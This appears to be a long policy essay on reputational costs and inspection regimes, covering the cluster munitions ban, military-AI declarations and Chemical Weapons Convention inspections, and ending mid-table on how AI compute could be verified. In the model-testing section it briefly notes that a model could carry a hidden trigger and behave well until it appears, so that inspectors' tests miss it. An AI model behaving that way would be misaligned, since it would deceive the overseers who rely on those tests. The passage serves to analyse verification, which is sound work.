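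In 2019 political scientists tested whether the public in powerful democracies cares if foreign forces obey the laws of war. They surveyed 2,009 people in the United States, 2,198 in the United Kingdom and 2,051 in France, using quotas to make each sample broadly representative. Everyone read about an imaginary war between a foreign government and an armed opposition group, and was told that recent reports had found each side either "following" or "violating" international laws on how combatants may fight. The researchers chose that word at random for each side separately and kept the rest of the text the same.

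The table gives average approval of how each side was fighting, where 0 is strong disapproval and 1 is strong approval.

| Country | Government: violating | Government: following | Opposition: violating | Opposition: following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| United Kingdom | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| France | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Approval was 21% to 55% higher for forces that followed the law. The study found no evidence that people excused one side's violations because the other side was also breaking the law. Unlike reciprocity, reputation can therefore give a force a reason to comply even when its opponent does not.

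People were less willing to act on their principles. On a seven-point scale from sanctions to aid, where 4 meant doing nothing, British support for helping the government side rose from about 4.2 to 5.0 if that side obeyed the law. French support for helping the opposition did not change significantly. Few people wanted to send troops. The largest effect was in the United States, where support for intervening on the opposition's side rose from about 8.5% to 16%.

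In a smaller American survey of 549 people in March 2024, national interests did not override these attitudes. Compliance raised approval of the foreign government from 0.35 to 0.55 when the researchers said that important American interests were at stake, and from 0.43 to 0.53 when they said that American interests were low.

This is good evidence that information about compliance can change opinions, and weaker evidence that changed opinions lead to action. But it tests only the later steps towards reputational damage, because the researchers told people outright who had broken the law. In a real war, the accused government would deny it. The researchers also asked about foreign forces, and earlier studies have found that Americans and others care much less about enemy civilians when their own army is fighting. Finally, because the study compares "following" with "violating", it can't show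 how much of the gap comes from rewarding good conduct and how much from penalizing bad conduct.

### The ban on cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are the most useful test of whether stigma can restrain states without the support of the main military powers. Each one opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area, and the bomblets that fail to explode can kill people for decades. In November 2006 states failed to agree within the CCW to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, in the Oslo process. More than a hundred states took part. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008 and opened it for signature in Oslo that December, as EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Cluster munitions* recounts. The convention bans using, making, stockpiling and transferring the weapons, and helping anyone else to do so. The United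 States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join.

Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* calls treaties like this a puzzle for theories in which powerful states make and enforce the rules. Part of the explanation is how campaigners argued. Human Rights Watch (2025) recalls that when several governments wanted exemptions for supposedly safer models, campaigners challenged them to prove that any particular model was accurate and reliable enough to avoid excessive harm to civilians. Norwegian People's Aid, a group that clears mines, found that around 10% of bomblets failed to explode on impact, and that 25% of those with self-destruct devices did not work as intended. Campaigners could make a similar demand of armies that want autonomous weapons, but unlike unexploded bomblets in a field, the people a drone would have misidentified on some other day can't be counted.

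The stigma reached companies even in countries that had not joined the treaty. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in August 2016 that it would stop making them. Abramson and Jensen report in *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* that the company cited reduced orders and the difficulty of getting official approval for sales in the "current political environment". Northrop Grumman later distanced itself from the weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2021) inferred that avoiding the label of cluster munition producer had become worth more than the business. Falling demand could explain part of Textron's decision, but the trouble with approvals suggests that politics also mattered.

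Members have an excellent record of compliance. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), no state is confirmed to have used, produced or transferred cluster munitions after joining, and 42 members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million bomblets. Some of this is selection, since states that expected to need cluster munitions had good reason not to join. But armies had paid for the weapons they destroyed and might have wanted them later.

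Non-members have been much less restrained. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) lists use by Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025). According to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026), the State Department told Congress in August 2026 of plans to deliver almost 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, but Mines Action Canada reports that production has since resumed under a three-year contract with the Pentagon. The stigma made using or supplying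 these weapons embarrassing, but it did not stop governments that thought they needed them.

Lithuania's departure is a test of how much stigma hurts a member that leaves. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions*. The ICRC said that no state had withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty before. At least 47 countries condemned the decision. Lithuania had followed the treaty's own exit procedure, so it broke no promise, and as a small country close to Russia it had an obvious military reason to leave. Its allies did not expel it from anything. By September 2026, however, no other member had left, and Vanuatu had joined. A draft review for the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) says that the treaty has strengthened the global norm, but also that fewer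 states are now joining and that non-members still use the weapons.

Members met in Laos that month to review the treaty. A Cambodian official told Agence Kampuchea Presse that the meeting condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone (*Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use*, 2026). The official also estimated that Thailand had fired six to seven million bomblets into Cambodia. That figure comes from one side of the conflict, but if it is even roughly right, Thailand was not very worried about being condemned.

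The convention's supporters also have better evidence than critics of military AI can expect. Cluster munitions leave casings and unexploded bomblets, and any use by a member is a violation. Even so, investigators can't always identify the user. It is still unclear who used the weapons in northern Mali in May 2026. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports allegations that Israel, the United States or both used them in Iran that year, but researchers for the annual Cluster Munition Monitor could not verify the claims.

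### Voluntary promises on military AI

In February 2023 the US State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes it as part of an American effort to reach non-binding understandings, while many other states wanted a treaty. More than 50 states had endorsed a revised version by the end of 2024, though Russia and China had not. Endorsing states say they will carry out legal reviews, train their personnel, test their systems and keep the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. The revision dropped probably the clearest promise in the original, that people would keep control of decisions about using nuclear weapons.

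A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague the same month, and China endorsed the joint statement there. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries supported a "Blueprint for Action", including the United States but not China. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). Hiebert reports that only 35 of the 85 countries taking part signed the summit's declaration, "Pathways to Action", and that the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not.

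None of these four states broke a promise by declining to sign, so Guzman's theory gives little reason to expect a direct penalty. Others can still learn something from a refusal about what to expect, though perhaps not much. The United States signed in 2024 under Joe Biden and declined in 2026 under Donald Trump. By Brewster's reasoning, an ally that attributes the signature to Biden should attribute the refusal to Trump, and neither is much help in predicting what an American army will do in 2035.

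The wording causes a bigger problem for states that did endorse the Political Declaration. The declaration says, for example, that states should ensure their personnel exercise "appropriate care" in developing and using military AI. If an endorsing state bombed a wedding and killed 30 people after its software mistook the guests for a militia, the government could say that its officers took appropriate care. Critics might disagree, but they couldn't point to anything specific that the government had promised and failed to do.

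The public could more easily detect a breach of a specific promise about disclosure. Suppose the same government had promised to publish the findings of an inquiry within 90 days of any strike in which the UN reported more than ten civilian deaths. On day 91 anyone could see whether it had done so, without learning anything about the software. A reluctant government could publish something uninformative, so the promise would also have to specify what the findings must contain. Fewer states would sign such a promise, but breaking it would surprise people and so damage the state's reputation.

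Vague promises may have other uses. They keep officials talking and give an ally something to cite when it asks awkward questions in private. They also bring in states that would never accept a precise rule, though the count at A Coruña suggests that even modest language no longer attracts the major powers.

Accused governments can also do a lot to shape what others conclude. Morse and Pratt (2019) argue that states accused of breaking international rules choose their answers to limit the damage to their reputation. They may deny the violation or call it an accident. AI makes it easier to claim an accident, because software does fail in ways its users did not intend. A government that blames a software fault protects its reputation for good faith but somewhat damages its reputation for competence. Allies that share intelligence with it and companies that supply it should care about both,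 and some of these companies have set their own limits on military use.

### Public records of incidents

The Cluster Munition Monitor suggests how outsiders could give armies a stronger reputational reason to comply. Campaigners have published it every year since 2010, without needing permission from the governments concerned. They separate confirmed use from allegations, name the users they can identify and report who still makes the weapons. A similar record for military AI could list reported errors, civilian deaths and official explanations, and note how good the evidence is for each. UNIDIR's consultations with governments before the A Coruña summit covered how armies should respond to incidents, but a public record would go further because armies could not keep the results private.

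Such a record would help most with repeated failures, because dated public reports would show that an army had been told of an error before repeating it. They would also help allies and courts that must decide whether there is a clear risk of further violations.

However, the record could easily mislead people about which armies are careless. Suppose two armies each make 20 serious targeting errors with AI in a year, and journalists and leaks expose half of the first army's errors but only a tenth of the second's. The record then shows ten errors for the first army and two for the second, so the more secretive army looks five times as careful. Governments would learn to protect their reputations by releasing less information.

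Compilers could reduce this bias by recording every strike credibly reported to have killed civilians, whether or not anyone can show that AI was involved. Outsiders found out who had bombed the school in Minab long before they had reliable information about the software. The compilers could ask the attacker whether AI helped select the target of each strike and what checks a person made, and publish any refusal to answer. An army that refused every time would still hide its errors, but allies could see how often it had refused.

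## How chemical industry inspection works

Anyone compiling a public record of AI incidents would depend on leaks, wreckage and what armies chose to release. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), by contrast, have a legal right to enter factories, read their accounts and take samples. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the treaty created and which is based in The Hague. By 2025, 193 states had joined the treaty, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not.

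Most of what a state needs to make chemical weapons has peaceful uses, a difficulty that also arises with AI. The treaty could not ban the ingredients, so it banned their use for weapons, and negotiators then had to find things that inspectors could count.

### A ban defined by purpose

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but Germany also released it as a weapon at Ypres in 1915. The CWC treats any toxic chemical, and any precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. India's national authority, NACWC, reproduces the treaty's list of permitted purposes, which includes industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. The list also includes law enforcement and military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket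 fuel.

The condition about amounts gives inspectors something to measure. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of the nerve agent sarin, but it doesn't need a truckload.

A ban defined by purpose also covers chemicals its drafters never thought of. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Russia denies responsibility for the death. Epibatidine is on none of the treaty's lists, but the OPCW's head replied in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon. The same chemical can also be legal in one setting and illegal in another. Police may use the tear gas CS against rioters, but soldiers may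 not use it as a method of warfare.

Inspectors can't see intentions, so routine inspection relies on lists of chemicals, production figures and records, which are only indirect evidence of what a factory is for.

### Which plants are open to inspection

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. A further category covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals (organic chemicals are most compounds containing carbon). Some of these plants could switch to making weapons. For example, a plant that makes phosphorus-based pesticides has much of the equipment needed to make nerve agents.

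The thresholds and time limits in this table come from *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a UK government guide for British firms. The inspection figures come from the Director-General's 2026 statement.

| Category | Examples | Yearly amount that opens a site to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Any declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit | 11 |
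| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many pesticides, solvents and drug ingredients | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

Companies have to declare their work at lower amounts than those that open them to routine inspection. For example, a site that uses thiodiglycol must declare it above one tonne a year but is open to routine inspection only above ten. The treaty exempts plants that make only explosives or hydrocarbons such as petrol. Chlorine is on no schedule and is not organic, so a chlorine plant does not have to declare anything, although filling a bomb with chlorine is as illegal as filling it with sarin.

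### One plant from declaration to closure

Suppose a company in northern England uses about 55 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make dye. One chemical step would turn that liquid into mustard gas.

The company reports to the British government, which reports to the OPCW. The government declares the activities expected at each Schedule 2 site in the next calendar year by 1 November, and those of the previous year by 31 March. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes collecting this information from about 350 organisations. Nine declared activities at the Schedule 2 level that year, none at the Schedule 3 level, and 66 declared large-scale production of other organic chemicals.

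Of the 90 states that had activities to declare for 2024, 21 missed the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

The OPCW uses an algorithm to choose sites, based on the risk each one poses and how long ago inspectors last visited. In British experience, a Schedule 2 site can expect an inspection every three or four years. The dye company gets at least 48 hours' notice. Two to four inspectors then arrive, or up to six if they plan to take samples. Two British officials and an adviser from the government's defence laboratory escort them throughout.

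Managers have up to three hours to explain the site to the inspectors. The inspectors then walk through the declared plant and usually ask to see control rooms, laboratories, waste treatment, warehouses and disused buildings. They also ask to see the first-aid room and the fire station, probably because antidotes and protective suits can reveal which chemicals a site handles. For example, a large stock of nerve agent antidote would be hard to explain at a dye factory.

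Most of the remaining work is accounting. The inspectors compare three years of invoices, production logs and waste records with the declarations, and calculate how much of the chemical should be left. If the dye company began the year with 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol, bought 60, turned 55 into dye and lost one as waste, its tanks should hold 16 tonnes. If they hold only 11, the company has to explain where the other five tonnes went, because that is enough to make several tonnes of mustard gas.

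The inspectors may also test for scheduled chemicals that the company did not declare. Company staff take the samples while inspectors and officials watch, and the inspectors normally analyse them on site. Samples go to a laboratory abroad only as a last resort and with British agreement. Sampling is rare. It took place at one of the three British industrial sites that inspectors visited in 2025.

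Within 24 hours of finishing, the team writes a preliminary report, which the company and the government can correct before both sides sign it. Officials check that the inspectors have wiped their computer drives and are not taking papers without permission. The final report usually follows within two weeks.

Inspectors often find small errors, such as an outdated company name, and ask the company to correct them in its next declaration. They record larger ones, such as an undeclared plant or a badly wrong production figure, as issues requiring further attention. If missing records or locked doors prevented them from doing their job, they report an "uncertainty". Such reports are very rare, and every other member learns from them that the host state has not shown that it is complying. A company that loses its invoices can therefore cause trouble for its country even if it has made nothing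 illegal, and in Britain it risks prosecution. If no problems remain, the OPCW and the British government close their files within about 30 days.

If the company had made unlisted organic chemicals instead, it would have had five days' notice and one day of inspection. The inspectors would check only the previous year's total production and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reprints the rules for such sites, Part IX of the treaty's Verification Annex, from South African law. They require a standing agreement on how to inspect a site only if the host state wants one. Inspectors who ask to see parts of the site beyond the declared plants must agree with the host state on how much access they get.

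### Why companies accepted inspection

In the 1980s Iraq made mustard gas from thiodiglycol bought abroad. A Dutch court later convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for supplying more than a thousand tonnes of the chemical. Chemical companies did not want the public to associate them with such sales. They also expected governments to agree on some form of inspection eventually, and wanted to influence the rules while they were still being negotiated. In 1989 company representatives met officials from more than 60 countries in Canberra, and firms in several countries opened their plants for trial inspections. Negotiators could learn from these trials what inspectors did and did not need to see.

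Companies also had money at stake. From 2000, the treaty barred member states from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside it. Before the US Senate voted on ratification, the main American chemical trade association warned that staying out could cost its companies about $600 million a year in exports. The Senate voted in favour in April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect.

Companies still worry that an inspector will learn a recipe or a customer's name. The treaty therefore provides for managed access, a set of rules that let inspectors check what they need to while the host protects unrelated secrets. According to the British guide, staff may remove papers from an office, cover equipment and log off computers. They can also limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area, or let the team pick one filing cabinet at random instead of reading all of them. The OPCW's chemical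 analysers can run in a "blinded" mode that compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and hides everything else, so an inspector can confirm that a tank contains no nerve agent precursor without learning what is in it.

Random choice works because the company does not know which cabinets the inspectors will pick. If one of ten cabinets contained evidence of a violation, inspectors who opened three at random would have a 30% chance of finding it. Detection would be far from certain, but the risk might worry a company that was hiding something.

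A host that uses managed access still has to prove that it is complying. If a company covers a reactor, it has to find another way to show what the reactor does. The British guide warns that routine use of managed access will make inspectors suspicious. Confidentiality rules continue to protect the company after the visit. Inspectors may seek only information relevant to the treaty, OPCW staff see sensitive material only if they need it, and unauthorised disclosure is a crime in Britain.

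### How many sites inspectors reach

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which would restore the level members first set in 2015. In the early 2010s, the OPCW counted nearly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection. If that number is still similar, inspectors visit about 4% of them a year.

From 2023 to 2025, inspectors made 13 visits to British sites making unlisted organic chemicals. About 69 such sites were declared each year, so at that rate an average site would wait about 16 years between visits.

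More money alone would not close this gap, because the treaty limits how many of these inspections a state has to accept. The annual limit for a state's Schedule 3 and organic chemical sites combined is three inspections plus 5% of the number of such sites, up to a maximum of 20. Britain made 70 declarations in these categories for its 2024 report, so it could expect at most six inspections, and it received six. A country with 1,000 such sites would receive at most 20, or one for every 50 sites. Coverage can therefore be thinnest in the countries with the largest chemical industries, where a diversion would be hardest to spot in the figures.

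The OPCW may struggle to carry out even the inspections it has planned. Its Director-General warned in March 2026 that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing that year's plan. Late payments by members had forced the organisation to draw three million euros from its reserve in 2025, and it narrowly avoided drawing more that November.

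Routine inspection is still useful at this rate. It makes diverting chemicals from a declared plant risky, because the company would have to falsify several years of records that its suppliers and customers can contradict. It has also led governments to pass laws, license dangerous chemicals and find out what their own industries make. But a government that wants a secret weapons programme will probably put it at an undeclared site, where routine inspectors have no right to go. The small number of reported "uncertainties" is therefore hard to interpret, since inspectors would find few problems at declared sites whether states were honest or had hidden their violations elsewhere.

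An example of this limit came in June 2025, when an air attack hit an Iranian facility next to a declared site. The OPCW had no mandate to inspect the facility because it was undeclared, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025). Being undeclared is not evidence of a violation, because most buildings in any country contain nothing that must be declared.

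### Declared stockpiles and hidden ones

The regime's greatest success came from overseeing the destruction of declared weapons, not from visiting dye factories. States declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and inspectors watched them destroy all of it. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, although their final deadline was 2012. Inspectors could verify this work well because the owners had told them where the weapons were. They could count shells, test the contents and stay while workers destroyed the weapons.

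The same method cannot prove that a state declared everything. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. If Britain is right, Russia had kept or made at least a small amount of nerve agent that it did not declare.

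Syria is a much larger failure. It joined the CWC in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities, and inspectors oversaw the destruction of all of them. Yet government forces later used sarin and chlorine, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

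From 2014, a special team compared Syria's declaration with samples, interviews and documents, and found that they did not match. It identified 26 outstanding issues, of which Syria had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Inspectors could tell that the declaration was false, but not where the missing weapons were. Bashar al-Assad's government controlled the sites, the witnesses and the archives, so the OPCW reported gaps for a decade without finding what was missing.

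Access improved after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. By June 2026 the new government had facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to UN News (*Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been part of the programme.

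Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. Former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the inspectors asked the Syrian authorities not to move them. When the team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found possible pieces of them there. Syria opened an investigation, but nobody can now test what the cylinders contained.

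In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the newly discovered bombs, according to its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) calls this the first such effort since 2014. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible, partly because Israeli air strikes hit some of the sites.

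Other members punished Assad's government slowly and mildly. They suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW in April 2021, four years after the Khan Shaykhun attack. In July 2026 they restored those rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). American missiles and air strikes in 2017 and 2018 were harsher, but individual governments launched them outside the treaty.

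### The inspection nobody requests

Because a state might hide weapons at an undeclared site, the treaty allows any member to request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused state may not refuse, and its government gets 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours.

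According to the British guide, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The Director-General's long account in March 2026 of disputes over Syria, Ukraine, Sudan and Russia mentions none, although a challenge inspection could have tested accusations made in several of them. The OPCW and its members have practised the procedure in exercises, so lack of preparation is unlikely to be why states haven't used it.

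A state takes a risk when it requests an inspection. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a warehouse holds nerve agent, and inspectors would find it half the time if it were there. The inspectors have a 40% chance of finding proof and a 60% chance of finding nothing. If they find nothing, the accuser should still think it about 67% likely that the warehouse held nerve agent. But the accused state would announce that international inspectors had cleared it, and other governments might be less willing to believe the accuser's next warning.

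The procedure also gives the host some time to hide things. The host may dispute the boundaries of the site and can keep inspectors out for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving in the meantime, which makes it harder to remove a hundred shells but may not stop someone from destroying documents or cleaning a laboratory. Managed access then applies inside the site as well.

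The accuser may also have to reveal how it knew where to look, which could expose a spy or a tapped phone. It may expect the accused to demand a visit to one of its own military laboratories in return. In 1984 Vice-President George H. W. Bush proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but the United States later backed away from the idea because the same rule would have opened American secret sites to inspectors.

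Requesting a challenge inspection probably gets harder the longer no state does it. Yearly requests would be an ordinary diplomatic irritation, but after almost three decades without one, the first would look like a grave accusation. Governments prefer less confrontational steps, such as sharing intelligence privately or asking for an explanation under the treaty. In June 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan to clarify allegations that it had used chemical weapons. Sudan replied in writing, but a request for clarification doesn't give anyone the right to check the answer.

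The unused right may still deter some violations, because a government planning a secret factory can't rule out that somebody will eventually invoke it. But nobody can measure this effect, and Assad's government was evidently willing to take the risk.

### Investigating an attack

After a suspected chemical attack, the OPCW has to find out what happened at a particular place and time, which routine inspections can't establish. In Syria, a Fact-Finding Mission set up in 2014 investigated whether toxic chemicals had been used in attacks, but not who was responsible. A joint team with the United Nations identified perpetrators until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017. The following year, OPCW members, none of whom has a veto, voted to create their own Investigation and Identification Team.

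The team's January 2026 report on the town of Kafr Zeita shows how specific such findings can be. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter controlled by the elite Tiger Forces had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system between 19:00 and 19:40 on 1 October 2016. The attack injured 35 people and affected dozens more. The investigation took almost two years and ended more than nine years after the attack. By then the new government was providing access and original documents, which Assad's government would have been very unlikely to do.

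Ukraine has received more limited help. At its request, OPCW teams made three technical assistance visits and confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS. For the third visit, Ukrainian investigators had collected grenades, soil and vegetation near an observation post. The OPCW checked that nobody could have tampered with the samples in transit, and two laboratories analysed them separately. The results showed what the grenades contained but not who had used them. In July 2025 Ukraine asked for a mechanism to identify the perpetrators. The OPCW's staff replied that Ukraine should take the proposal to the other members, since the staff's mandate to name perpetrators covers only Syria.

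In Sudan the staff could do even less. By March 2026 they had received no sufficiently substantiated request for an investigation, and the Director-General told members that the organisation had no authority to start one itself. Sudan had declared that it had no relevant industrial activities in 2024. The declaration may well be accurate, because American officials believe the army's weapon was chlorine, which no plant has to declare.

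## Whether AI companies and computing facilities could be inspected in the same way

Inspectors of military AI would need to count something as concrete as the tonnes and invoices at a chemical plant. They could look at the chips that do the calculations, the datasets that developers use for training, or the trained models, which are large files of numbers called weights.

Chips are the part of AI most like a listed chemical, because they are physical objects with serial numbers and few companies can make the best ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the fast memory used with them, and that only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. In this respect, AI inspectors would start with an easier task than the OPCW, which has thousands of chemical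 plants to watch. But an inspector can learn less about an owner's plans from a chip than from a tank of thiodiglycol, because the same chip can switch from translating text to ranking targets.

A dataset can reveal more about purpose. Half a million labelled drone photographs of soldiers would suggest that someone wants software to find them, but would not show whether the software will propose targets to an officer or attack on its own.

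The CWC also relies on thresholds, such as the 200 tonnes a year that open a phosgene plant to inspection. Some AI laws have set thresholds for compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run large AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A 2023 American executive order also set reporting thresholds, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these governments relied on figures from the companies themselves and had no independent technical way to check them. The EU law also exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military purposes.

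A compute threshold goes out of date faster than a chemical one. The lethal dose of sarin does not change, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. If that requirement halved each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²³ in five years. Inspectors would then have to lower the threshold and watch many more sites.

Inspectors cannot use accounting to detect copied software. A dye company that diverts thiodiglycol leaves a gap in its accounts, but if an army copies a model from a declared data centre to a hidden one, the original is still there and nothing is missing. Accounting works better for chip time, because a chip that spends an hour on one job cannot spend that hour on another.

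### Testing a model

A model test shows only how the model responded to the inputs that inspectors tried, whereas a chemical analyser can identify sarin regardless of who made it or what they meant to do with it. Suppose inspectors give a targeting model 300 randomly chosen pictures of ambulances, and it labels none of them as a military vehicle. They can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than about 1% of such pictures wrong, because a model with a 1% error rate would make no errors on 300 pictures only about 5% of the time. This result applies only to ambulances photographed in similar conditions, and the model might do much worse in snow or with a cheaper camera.

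The army could also change the model after the inspectors left, as it could with a drone's software. A developer could train a model to behave well until a trigger appears that inspectors would be unlikely to test for, such as a symbol in the corner of the picture.

Under the CWC, a chemical's quantity is partial evidence of its purpose, but a similar test does not work for general-purpose AI. The Claude language model that reportedly helped American forces pick targets in Iran also writes emails and computer code, and the amount of computing used would not reveal which of these tasks its user intended.

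### What finding a system would prove

Even if inspectors could solve all these problems, they would be enforcing limits on how armies use AI, whereas the CWC bans possessing chemical weapons. Inspectors who found an undeclared military data centre running a model that ranks buildings as targets would have found something that a law-abiding army may own.

Finding something is evidence of wrongdoing only if wrongdoers are more likely than others to have it. If 80% of careful armies and 80% of careless ones use software that ranks targets, an inspector who finds it has no more reason to suspect carelessness than before. By contrast, a hidden stock of nerve agent proves a violation because no state that complies with the Chemical Weapons Convention has one.

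States could create duties that are easier to inspect. They might ban one type of system outright, or agree that each army will declare its targeting models and run only versions its lawyers have reviewed. Using an undeclared model would then be a breach in itself. Such a rule would protect civilians only indirectly, since an army could use a declared model and still bomb a school because of an outdated record. But if inspectors could find out what an army's computers were running, the rule would at least stop the army from quietly replacing the reviewed version with another.

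### How compute verification would work

Most researchers who study how to inspect AI want rival states to be able to check each other's most powerful general-purpose models, because they fear that the models could help terrorists or escape human control. Their work is not about unlawful air strikes, but it is still the best guide to what inspectors could learn in a data centre.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification between declared and undeclared computing, much as the OPCW has to deal with both declared plants and secret ones. Inspectors must check that operators have described their declared work truthfully and that the resulting models pass any agreed tests. They must also check that known data centres are not being used for undeclared work and that nobody has hidden a data centre elsewhere.

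Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 advanced AI chips, which together draw roughly 10 megawatts. An inspection regime could work like this:

1. A register lists each chip's serial number, owner and location from the day it leaves the factory.
2. Between visits, trusted servers in known places send messages to the chips and time the replies. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a reply takes 10 milliseconds to make the round trip, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive early.
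3. Inspectors visit and check a random sample of chips against the register. If 5% were missing, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of revealing it.
4. The operator declares each large job, the chip-hours it took, and hashes of the code, data and model.
5. Inspectors compare the declared total with readings from power meters and from devices that monitor traffic between the chips.
6. They rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared jobs on a secure computer that both sides have vetted, and see whether the results match.
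7. They test the finished model on the same secure computer, which releases only the result, so that nobody walks away with a copy of the weights.

Comparing the declared jobs with the meter readings is like checking how much thiodiglycol is left in the tanks. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the chips were busy throughout but the declared jobs add up to only 6.5 million, the operator has to explain the other 700,000. At a realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, those missing chip-hours are enough for about 10²⁴ operations, or a tenth of the EU threshold.

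An operator may try to fool inspectors during a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 American indictment in which prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers with the right labels and serial numbers, and one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Inspectors who read 60 serial numbers in that building would have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs and examine the labels for signs of tampering. They also suggest asking owners to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice, which is hard to do if the chips are in another country.

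The methods are at very different stages. This table draws on the assessments by Avellar and Grunewald, Ansari, and Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Export papers and checks on buyers | Who bought the chips | In use, though sellers can forge papers |
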